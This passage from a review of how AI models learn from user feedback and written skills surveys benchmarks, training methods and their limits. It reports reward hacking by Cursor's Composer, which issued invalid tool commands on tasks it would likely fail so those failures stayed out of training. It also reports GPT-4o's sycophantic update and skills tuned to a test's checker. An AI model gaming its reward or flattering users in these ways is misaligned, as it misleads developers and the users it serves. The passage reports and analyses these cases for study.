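| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The method improved how well the models followed instructions but did little for reasoning. The smaller model got slightly worse at mathematics and coding, as did the larger one when the conversations were random. The replies were not good examples, since ordinary fine-tuning on them cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9% and its MMLU-Pro score to 51.2%.

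The method also handles irrelevant messages fairly well. When a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout, so the email hardly affected training. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words like "Hey" got large negative advantages.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their training raises the user's satisfaction. One assumption is that the model applies Bayes' rule and treats the follow-up as evidence about the reply that preceded it. A model that literally did this would often favour the kind of reply the user had complained about. For example, "I said YES or NO only" is much more likely after a long reply than after a bare "YES", so Bayes' rule would favour the long reply. In practice, the method depends on the model understanding the complaint and acting on it, which may be why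 the results were more mixed for the smaller Qwen model.

### Does the feedback improve the revision?

An earlier paper, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), reported less encouraging results. When a strong model revised a weaker model's reply using the user's feedback, the revision was not necessarily better than a fresh answer from the strong model. Training on such data improved scores on one benchmark, MTBench, but not on a harder one.

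Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the usual evaluation misses the benefit of user feedback. They had two models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the reported fault 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller model did so 53% and 26% of the time. Yet when only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

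If the judge can't detect the fault either, it may choose the smoother answer. Jin and colleagues' filter could fail in a similar way, discarding a rewrite because the reward model didn't detect what the user had noticed. The filter still helped overall, since without it the gain from rewrites on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these percentages suggest. Another model judged whether each fault was fixed, and it agreed with a human checker only slightly more often than chance. When the researchers planted the mistakes, the model and the checker agreed closely, and the feedback helped there too. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions made with the feedback in context and did not train on them.

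### Separating corrections from preferences

A message can mix different kinds of feedback with unrelated requests. Suppose a user responds to the faulty list of primes with "1 isn't prime. Put the list in a table. And what's the capital of Peru?" The first sentence is a correction that applies for every user, the second is a preference, and the third is a question unrelated to the reply.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split each message into such parts and test each part against the original request. A part is a fix if every fully acceptable answer must satisfy it, and an optional refinement if only some acceptable answers do. Anything unrelated, unclear or contradictory produces no training target. In one set of real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the parts as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as neither. Training on whole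 messages would therefore turn many personal preferences into general rules.

One approach is to train two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. The first learns users' corrections with Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. The second reads the request and the first adapter's answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or writes a note about what to change.

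With simulated users on MemoryBench, a benchmark for learning from feedback, this raised Qwen3-8B's average on new tasks from 49.2 to 55.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, applied to the whole messages, reached only 49.6. Much of the benefit came from learning when to leave an answer alone. On IFEval, another model scored 69.7% with the full method but 57.6% when the second adapter had no examples of this, about eight points below its score before any training.

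The gains were smaller with real users. When scored by a reward model, the trained model beat the logged replies only about one percentage point more often than before training, and its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. Li and colleagues found usable feedback for 97% of the tasks with simulated users but only 50% of those with real users. Results from simulated users, which are common in this field, probably overstate what the same methods would achieve after release.

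### Training every night

All these methods trained on archives of old conversations. If a deployed model trained every night on that day's work, each mistake could affect the next day's training. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this 127 times, for periods of up to a year. In most runs, a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) did 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained an adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted. The model initially scored about 13 out of 100 on separate test tasks, and the table shows its average score after two weeks.

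| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| A check of the true outcome | 63.2 |
| A rule that read the user's verdict without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself, without the user's words | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves averaged 55 and 45 after a week, then lost much of what they had learned. In five runs that lasted a year, the average for models that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A run that used true outcomes was still at 61.

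Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate, fixed model that read users' reactions. When the simulated users became more realistic, this model scored politeness as approval. One shopper, for whom the model being trained had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the fixed model gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five runs collapsed after training on one to three such messages on the first night.

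An improved reader first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failed attempts. These runs learned only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the runs that used true outcomes, but Kongsilp couldn't establish whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

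Careful reading didn't help when users couldn't tell what had happened. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see the database where the agent was supposed to change their bookings, so they sincerely thanked it for work it hadn't done. Of the conversations accepted as training examples, 80% were failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%.

Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a higher share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended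 below 28, and it never learned anything.

The models were tiny, and nearly all they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase. They bought something in 19% of the tests before training and in 99% after two weeks of lessons based on true outcomes, but the products didn't match the requests any better. A larger model learning something subtler may not decay the same way. The point about what users can see should still apply to larger models, because no reader can recover information the user never had.

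### Keeping lessons outside the weights

The agent in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) writes a short rule after each task about what to do in such a situation, and stores it in a searchable memory. When the agent later finds the rule, the text enters its context without any change to its weights.

They tested this on 97 banking tasks, which the agent worked through four times. Without the memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts, though it could always search the bank's policy documents. With the memory, it succeeded in 10.3% when it learned after each task only whether it had succeeded, and in 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With these corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without the memory. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to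 39.7%.

The experiment is good evidence that memory helps with recurring cases, but it doesn't test new kinds of task. The memory may simply have stored the answers to tasks the agent would see again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the rules describe situations, that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that each model did better when it read the other's memory. Mistral reached 28.9% with Claude's rules, but both models worked on the same 97 tasks. When an agent first attempted the later tasks, its memory already held rules from most of the others, yet it did hardly better than without them. The three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

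Li and colleagues' results on new tasks favour changing the weights. Qwen3-8B averaged lower with each of four other memory systems than with no memory. The two findings are compatible because a stored rule is most useful when success depends on a fact the model lacks, such as a bank's policy for a particular case. A habit such as answering at the right length applies to too many situations to look up each time.

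### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The best-documented case of user ratings going wrong in training is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On 28 April it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

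The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' tendency to favour agreeable answers probably made the model more sycophantic. The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

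Before the release, a small group of users had tried the new version and liked it. That trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was likely to share the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response.

OpenAI responded by adding such tests and letting behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it takes longer to measure and is harder to trace to any particular reply.

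### A coding product that retrains on use

Programmers give more useful feedback by keeping or discarding suggested code than by rating it. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the user's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it by reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept or reject. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. One version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If usage was otherwise the same, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

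The company later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the team turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, runs tests to catch any decline, and releases the result. The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. In a comparison with live users, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest, and they are in much the same behaviour that the training rewards.

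Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. At first, Cursor excluded from training any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

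Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people with work to do reject results that would pass a benchmark. This is plausible for a model that stops editing code, but less convincing for a hidden security flaw, which a user may keep for months because nothing seems wrong.

### Objections to learning from users

Users can be wrong or malicious. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell a harmless message from a manipulative one. They suggest adding principles to the prompt the model uses when it rereads its reply, so that it could discount bad feedback. This would depend on the model knowing better than the user. Kongsilp proposes learning only from clear verdicts on results the user could check, and adding verified outcomes where they exist.

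Users who give feedback may also differ from those who don't. Jin and colleagues trained only on English conversations from people who had returned several times and given meaningful feedback. In a sample of WildChat users, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners, so a model that learned a single default from them would suit the larger group. To address this, Jin and colleagues train with personas and use data from many people. Data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten. But personas don't help someone who has never given feedback.

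Training on whatever users ask can also make a model lose other skills. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, this happened even when lessons were chosen by true outcome. The larger model's airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which were not in its training, fell from 32% to 10%. Kleine Buening and colleagues found no such loss on three general tests of Qwen3-8B. The model also kept earlier preferences when it learned three compatible ones in turn over 1,500 simulated exchanges, though that covers a much shorter period than a year of updates. Tablan and colleagues avoid the problem by not changing the weights, although the agent can still wrongly apply a stored rule to a case that only looks similar.

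People who correct a chatbot may not expect their words to train it. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that such training needs transparency, consent and rules for how developers use the data. Kongsilp suggests training small models on the user's own device, so that the user's reactions never leave it. A shared memory raises the same issue without any training, since one customer's case can become a rule that an agent applies to another customer's. Tablan and colleagues instruct their agent to record general lessons and leave out names and account numbers, but the agent may not always follow that instruction. If a customer later objects, the operator can find the rule and delete it, whereas removing one conversation's influence from a model's weights may require retraining the model.

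## Written skills used while working

A skill is a written procedure for a whole type of task, which an agent can open while it works. It is longer than the rules that Tablan and colleagues' agent stored, which were short notes about particular situations. An expert can use a skill to pass on a way of working without producing training data. Like a stored rule, a skill changes the model's context and not its weights, so its author can revise it by editing a file.

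### What a skill contains

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four features. A skill contains a procedure rather than facts to look up, and it applies to a class of problems rather than one case. It consists of a text file called SKILL.md, with optional scripts, templates or examples. Because it is only a folder of files, it works with different models and agents.

Suppose four hospitals send blood test results in different units. A skill for combining them might look like this:

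```
---
name: combine-lab-results
description: Use when blood test results from several sources
  may be in different units.
---
1. List every test and every unit in the data. One column may
   contain several units.
2. Convert glucose to mmol/L (mg/dL divided by 18) and
   creatinine to µmol/L (mg/dL times 88.4).
3. If a unit is missing, find the unit that makes the value
   plausible. If none does, or more than one does, flag the row.
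4. Run scripts/check_ranges.py and inspect each row it lists.
5. Save the result as a new file. Keep the original.
```

A demonstration would be one such table with every row converted, and the model would have to infer the method from it. The script in step 4 is a tool that lists suspicious values, but it contains no guidance on when to run it or what to do about those values. A fact store could supply the number 88.4 to an agent that already knew to look for it. A general prompt, such as "You are a careful data analyst", applies to every task but gives no procedure for any of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries are not sharp. The skill above, for example, includes two conversion factors, which are facts.

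### How an agent finds and follows a skill

A harness, the software that connects a model to its files and tools, usually starts by putting only the name and description of each installed skill into the model's context. If a user asks for the average glucose level across the four hospitals, the model can match the request to the description above and open the file. The five steps then enter its context, and it runs the script when it reaches step 4. This gradual loading, which developers call progressive disclosure, lets an agent have many skills available without filling its context with instructions it doesn't need.

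Suppose one row gives a glucose level of 99 with no unit. In mmol/L that would be a medical emergency, but in mg/dL it is an ordinary result, so step 3 leads the agent to convert it to 5.5 mmol/L. Without the skill, the agent might average the 99 with values around 5.

The agent can also fail to open the skill, or open it and then do something else. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex often acknowledged what a skill contained and then worked out its own solution.

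Anthropic released this format in October 2025. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists Cursor, GitHub and Codex among the platforms that have since adopted it. For a revised version of *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million published skills, after removing duplicates within each source but not across sources. They managed to download about 767,000 of them, 60% of which had only one file. The average published skill scored 6.2 on their 12-point quality scale.

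### What SkillsBench measured

In the original version of the benchmark, from February 2026, agents attempted 84 tasks with and without skills. The 7,308 runs covered seven combinations of model and harness, and a program checked each result. Skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. The table shows pass rates in per cent for five of the 11 fields.

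| Field | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 34.2 | 86.1 | 51.9 |
| Manufacturing | 1.0 | 42.9 | 41.9 |
| Finance | 12.5 | 27.6 | 15.1 |
| Mathematics | 41.3 | 47.3 | 6.0 |
| Software engineering | 34.4 | 38.9 | 4.5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where pre-training text contains few of the necessary procedures. That text covers programming much more than it covers how factories work. Skills could also make up for a weaker model. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7% of the time with skills, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 passed 22.0% without them.

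Skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. In the revised version, which has 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, they lowered it on 13. The largest fall there was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so some of these results may be due to chance. After reading the agents' records, Li and colleagues found that some harmful skills required a much heavier method than the task needed. Others replaced a better approach the model would have chosen on its own, or recommended a program that the agent couldn't debug. They propose that skill writers state when a skill doesn't apply and include a simpler fallback.

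More instructions did not necessarily help. In the February version, tasks with two or three skills gained 18.6 points and those with four or more gained 5.9. Exhaustive documentation lowered the pass rate by 2.9 points, though this figure comes from only 140 runs.

The researchers also told five of the seven agents to write down useful procedures before starting each task. These agents scored 1.3 points lower on average than when they had no written skill. Their notes were often too vague to help, such as "use pandas for data processing" with no details of how to use pandas, a common programming library.

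In the revised version, one session wrote the skills and a fresh session used them. Three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower in this setup than without skills. Some of the skills contained errors stated with confidence. But in other runs the second session never found the files, or writing them interfered with the task, so the lower scores only partly reflect how well models write skills.

### Objections to the benchmark

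*SkillsBench Review* gives the most detailed criticism. It points out that the healthcare result, the largest in the table, rests on two tasks, and that the manufacturing result rests on three. The revised version has no separate healthcare category, and its gain in software engineering is 11.6 points instead of 4.5. The differences between fields therefore depend heavily on which tasks and models a researcher tests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, adds that these differences may also reflect how strict the checking programs were or how well each skill was written, and calls for independent replication.

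Contributors generally submitted a task and its skills together. In one task, the agent had to compare investment funds' holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, and the skill included a script for those same two quarters. The benchmark's rules forbid skills that contain answers or task-specific details, and an automatic check looks for such content. A skill can pass this check and still fit its task better than anything a user would find in a public library.

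The selection of tasks probably also raised the average. Li and colleagues report that reviewers ran each candidate task with and without its skills and rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference. They also chose skills from the top quarter of their quality scale. Because skills lengthen the context, some of the gain could come from having more relevant text of any kind. The researchers say they would need to compare skills with other texts of the same length to rule this out.

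A program grades every result as pass or fail, so the benchmark leaves out work that depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a court would enforce a non-compete clause. It also hardly tests whether an agent can pick the right skill from a large collection. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a way to test this, in which agents choose from a library of installed skills and sometimes carry over memories from earlier work.

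These objections mainly affect the size of the gain. *SkillsBench* is good evidence that a skill closely matched to a task can help a great deal, but 16 points probably overestimates the gain from a typical skill in ordinary use.

### Do people write better skills than models?

Li and colleagues concluded from the February results that effective skills need human expertise that models can't reliably supply. At first sight, *SkillLearnBench* supports them. Zhong and colleagues had six models write skills in four ways:

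- writing the skill once, from the task and one example;
- writing it, trying it out and revising it without outside help;
- revising it after asking questions of a teacher model that could see a human-written skill;
- following Anthropic's own procedure for creating skills.

The same agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used all the skills on 100 versions of 20 tasks. It succeeded 10.2% of the time with no skill and 74.5% with human-written skills. The best combination of model and method reached 38.8%. The share of the gap that it closed was

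$$\frac{38.8 - 10.2}{74.5 - 10.2} \approx 0.445$$

which Zhong and colleagues give as about 45%. That figure comes from the best of 24 combinations. The best method averaged 31.1% across the six models and closed about a third of the gap.

The design favoured human-written skills. Zhong and colleagues kept a version of a task only if an agent had solved it at least once with the human-written skill and had usually failed without one. They applied no such filter for the models' skills. The human authors also made more use of the format. A third of their skills included scripts, while nearly all the models' skills contained only instructions.

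In a longer test on office tasks, one model revised its skills over several rounds. The skills kept improving when the model had answers from the teacher, but when it had only its own review of its attempts, they improved once and then got much worse.

### Revising a skill against measured results

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a method developed largely at Microsoft, treats writing a skill as a form of training. The model that does the tasks stays fixed, and only the skill file changes. In each step, this model attempts a batch of tasks, usually 40, with the current skill. A second model reads the scored attempts in small groups, looks for recurring mistakes and successes, and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. The software applies only the most promising edits, typically no more than four.

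It then tests the new version on a separate set of tasks and keeps it only if the score rises. The second model gets a record of the rejected edits so it can avoid proposing them again. The final score comes from a third set of tasks that was not used for the revisions.

The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-5.5 got right when given the skill in an ordinary chat. Another copy of GPT-5.5 wrote the skills in the third column in one go, from a description of each kind of task.

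| Test | No skill | Human-written | Model-written, unrevised | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from search results | 77.7 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Spreadsheets | 41.8 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 80.7 |
| Questions about office documents | 33.1 | 66.9 | 51.7 | 72.1 |
| Questions about scanned documents | 78.8 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Research-level mathematics (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 38.4 | 40.0 | 66.9 |
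| Simulated household tasks | 83.6 | 91.8 | 93.3 | 95.5 |

Yang and colleagues made 52 comparisons across seven models, these six tests and three ways of running the models. SkillOpt matched or beat the human-written skill and every other method in all of them. According to a shorter article, Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, the small GPT-5.4-mini averaged 64.3% with its revised skills, while the larger GPT-5.4 averaged 59.7% with no skill.

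The comparison between human and machine authors was uneven. The human-written skills were 145 to 516 tokens long, and nobody revised them after seeing how the models performed. SkillOpt used about 21 million tokens on attempts and revisions for the spreadsheet skill alone. The spreadsheet score was 47.5% when SkillOpt had only one training example, not much better than with the unrevised skill, and 78.0% when it had the full training set. The advantage therefore came mostly from seeing many scored attempts, and an expert who saw the same results could presumably have improved the human-written skill too.

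Some of what SkillOpt learned also concerned the tests themselves. One spreadsheet rule was to write calculated values instead of formulas, because the checking program read the cell values. In mathematics, a single accepted edit produced the whole gain. The resulting skill included an instruction to prefer the strongest statement the model could justify over weaker true ones. These rules are useful for the same kind of test, but they are not general expertise in spreadsheets or mathematics.

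Results from moving skills to new settings are consistent with this. The spreadsheet skill developed in Codex raised the score in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%, but the benchmark and checks were the same as in Codex. When Yang and colleagues moved a skill from one set of olympiad problems to another, it added only 1.3 to 3.7 points.

The strength of the model revising the skills also mattered. GPT-5.5 revised them in the main comparisons. When the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano revised its own spreadsheet skill, it scored 35.4%, below the 41.8% it scored with the human-written one. But in three similar tests, small models did slightly better with skills they had revised themselves than with human-written ones.

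In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested skills that models wrote from past attempts and that nobody checked before use. Across 150 combinations of skill writer, skill user and type of task, the skills helped in 75% of cases and did harm in 25%. Models that were good at a task did not always write helpful skills for it. GPT-5.4 was the best at spreadsheets without a skill, but its spreadsheet skills helped the least, adding 1.7 points on average. Skills written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was much weaker at spreadsheets, added 5.9.

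| Study | What the model had when it wrote the skill | Check before use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, February version | The task | None | 1.3 points worse than no skill |
| Zhong and colleagues | The task, one example and, in some methods, feedback | Trial attempts, in some methods | At best, 36 points below human-written skills |
| Huang and colleagues | Many past attempts | None | Better than no skill in 75% of cases |
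| Yang and colleagues | Many scored attempts, over repeated revisions | Each revision had to raise the score on separate tasks | At least as good as human-written skills in all 52 comparisons |

The studies used different tasks and models, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Still, the results suggest that models write poor skills when they rely only on what they learned in training, but good ones when they can measure the effect of each change. SkillOpt needs a reliable automatic score to measure those effects. Work such as giving medical advice has no such score, which makes an expert's written procedure harder to replace and also makes it harder to show that the procedure helps.

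### Building on expert skills in robot programming

An agent can also use skills as a starting point for something new. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI models write programs to control a simulated robot. The five tasks included hanging up a wrench, packing syringes and plugging in a USB-C connector. The models had 30 general skills for seeing, grasping and moving, and skills that experts had written for each task. Each model wrote a program, received a report on how it performed, and revised it twice.

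The researchers compared every line of the first programs with the code in the skills and counted lines with no exact match as new. The table shows the share of new lines and the percentage of objects the robot handled successfully in layouts the models had not practised on.

| Model | New code (%) | First program | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (highest effort) | 24 | 45 | 74 |
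| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 | 44 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4–7 | 43 | 48 |
| Kimi K3 | 4–7 | 39 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4–7 | 45 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4–7 | 38 | 44 |

A program written by people scored 82%. Chen and colleagues conclude that expert skills limit weaker models, which mostly recombine what they are given, and support stronger ones, which adapt the skills where those fall short. Four of the models in the table started within two points of each other and finished up to 28 points apart, so the score of a model's first program is a poor predictor of how well the model will repair it.

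Models that are better at robot programming may both write more of their own code and repair it better, so the comparison doesn't show that writing new code caused the improvement. The amount of new code also doesn't match the size of the improvement exactly. Opus 5.5 wrote more new code than Fable 5.1 but gained half as many points, partly because it started much higher. Even a small change to an expert's line made it count as new.

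A separate experiment with Opus 5 varied the detail of the reports the model received. The reports gave either only the outcome of each attempt (an episode), or also the result of every robot movement or of every skill the program used. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Before any report | Report per episode | Report per motion | Report per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a wrench | 0 | 7 | 45 | 90 |
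| Packing syringes | 0 | 90 | 55 | 50 |
| Meshing gears | 0 | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Plugging in USB-C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Routing a cable | 17 | 17 | 0 | 27 |
| All five tasks | 3 | 25 | 36 | 52 |

The wrench task shows why reports on each skill worked best overall. The robot kept missing the hook because the program had earlier misjudged the position of the ring on the wrench. The model that saw only the outcome kept changing the final reach. Reports on movements left out the position estimate because it involves no movement, but reports on skills included it. The argument for marking the first wrong step in a written solution is similar. In the syringe task, the final scene showed what had gone wrong, and the simplest report worked best.

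The programs' success rate also depended on the form of the information. It was 30% when the reports gave positions in room coordinates and 40% when they described the same scene by where objects were relative to one another. Marking the important parts, such as the ring on the wrench, raised it to 52%.

All of this feedback came from the simulator, which tracks the exact position of every object. Chen and colleagues did not test comments from people, who would have to judge positions by eye but might recognise the cause of a failure sooner. The agents used the feedback to revise their programs' code, and the models' weights did not change.

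## Training written skills into the model

A skill stored in a file helps only when the agent opens it, and its text takes up context each time. Some researchers therefore use skills as temporary training aids. The model practises with the text, or learns from work done with it, and later does the same kind of task without it. If the benefit remains, the model has internalised the skill.

### A test for internalisation

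The basic test is to remove the text and see whether the behaviour remains. It needs the model's success rate before training without the skill (*a*), before training with the skill (*b*), and after training without it (*c*). The share of the skill's benefit that the model has kept is

$$\frac{c - a}{b - a}$$

Suppose a model completes 40% of tasks by itself and 80% with the skill. After training with the skill, it completes 70% without it. That 30-point gain is three quarters of the original 40-point benefit. Some of it may come from practice alone, so the test also needs a copy of the model that trained for just as long and never saw the skill. If that copy completes 65%, only 5 of the 30 points are due to the skill.

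A trained model that does equally well with and without the text may have absorbed the skill, but it's also possible that the skill never helped or that the model no longer follows it.

The choice of tasks matters too. *Beyond Gain* (2026) compares aided and unaided runs to decide when an agent can stop using a skill. Its tasks state a goal but leave out the convention the skill teaches, so a model without the skill has to supply the convention itself. Testing on new tasks also shows whether a model has learned a procedure or memorised cases. Suppose a model has trained on data from four hospitals, using the last section's skill for combining blood test results.

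| What the model has learned | With the skill | Without it, same hospitals | Without it, a fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| To follow the text | Converts the units | Fails | Fails |
| The training cases | Converts the units | Converts the units | Fails |
| The procedure | Converts the units | Converts the units | Converts the units |

The fifth hospital's data should differ in ways that matter, such as mixing units within a column. A model that can recite "multiply creatinine by 88.4" could still fail by averaging values in different units.

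A model can fail a test of a skill it has learned. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) studied models that learn several skills in sequence. These models could lose the link between a request and the right skill, yet still carry out the skill once they had access to it.

### SKILL0: practising with less and less help

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, withdraw skills gradually during reinforcement learning. Their main test is ALFWorld, a text game with six kinds of household task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The model starts with six skill files. The one on cleaning, for example, tells it to go straight to the nearest sink once it has the object. Training then works as follows:

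1. The researchers sort a set of validation tasks into groups, one for each skill file.
2. The model practises with all the files in its context. It makes eight attempts at each task, and a form of GRPO reinforces the better ones.
3. Every ten training steps, the software measures the model's success on each group of validation tasks with and without skills. The difference is the file's helpfulness.
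4. The software drops any file that no longer helps, ranks the others by helpfulness and keeps the best ones, up to a limit.
5. The limit falls at each stage of training and reaches zero in the last, when the model practises with no skills at all.

With *N* files and *K* stages, the limit at stage *s* is

$$M_s = \left\lceil N \cdot \frac{K - s}{K - 1} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For six files and four stages, the limits are 6, 4, 2 and 0. If only three files still help in the second stage, the model practises with three, although the limit would allow four. Lu and colleagues used three stages in their own household runs, with limits of 6, 3 and 0.

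They compare the result with ordinary GRPO and with *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose finished agent still looks up relevant skills for each task. *SkillRL* has a stronger model write skills from an agent's successes and failures, then adds and revises skills as the agent trains. Its library grew from 55 skills to 100. The table shows percentage success rates on the household tasks and average accuracy on seven sets of questions that the model answers with a search engine.

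| Method | Skills in context at test | Household, 3B model | Household, 7B model | Search, 3B model | Search, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 79.9 | 81.8 | 36.4 | 41.9 |
| SkillRL | Yes | 82.4 | 89.9 | 38.9 | 47.1 |
| SKILL0 | No | 87.9 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 44.4 |

SKILL0's lead over SkillRL at 3 billion parameters is less impressive than it looks because Lu and colleagues ran SkillRL without its initial fine-tuning on examples of how to use skills and without revising the skills during training. When Xia and colleagues tested SkillRL on household tasks with a 7B model, leaving out the fine-tuning lowered the score from 89.9% to 65.2%, and leaving out the revisions lowered it to 84.4%. At 7B, SKILL0 matched the full version of SkillRL on household tasks and scored lower on search.

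The search results also depend heavily on one set of questions, Bamboogle, where the 3B model scored 63.7% with SKILL0 and 26.4% with GRPO. On the other six sets, SKILL0 averaged about one point less than GRPO. The MDSkill study, discussed below, reports 64.1% on Bamboogle for a similar 3B model trained by reinforcement learning without skills, so the skills may have had little to do with SKILL0's gain.

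The household results are better evidence because Lu and colleagues also varied how they withdrew the skills. These are the 3B model's scores with and without skills at test time.

| Files allowed at each stage | With skills (%) | Without skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| 6, 3, 0, without ranking the files | 76.6 | 62.9 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
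| 0, 0, 0 | – | 78.9 |

The model that could use up to six skill files throughout training came to depend on them. Without them, it did worse than the model that had never had any, and its success at heating tasks fell from 95.2% to 25.8%. Withdrawing the files in three stages raised the score nine points above training with no skills, but withdrawing them more gradually, over five stages, gave a much lower score. This is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' argument that small reductions keep training stable, and it leaves developers without a reliable rule for how fast to remove the files.

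The household test used the same six kinds of task as the training, so it shows that the model kept useful habits for those tasks, but not that it could apply them to new kinds.

### SkillCore: cutting the skill out of recorded work

SKILL0 needs a simulated world where the model can practise thousands of times. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recordings of real agent sessions. Of more than 3.3 million sessions, only 3.2% included a skill that the agent loaded successfully before continuing its work. The researchers wanted every user to benefit from widely useful skills, such as debugging procedures, without having to load them. They left task-specific skills, such as instructions for a company's private software, in files.

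The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 pick out good sessions in which the agent applied a widely useful skill. Claude then removed the request to load the skill, the skill's text and any remarks about using it, but kept the user's task and the agent's later actions. About 10,000 edited sessions passed the checks. In the blood test example, an edited session would go straight from the user's request to listing the units in each column. Supervised fine-tuning on these sessions teaches the model to take those steps without reading the skill.

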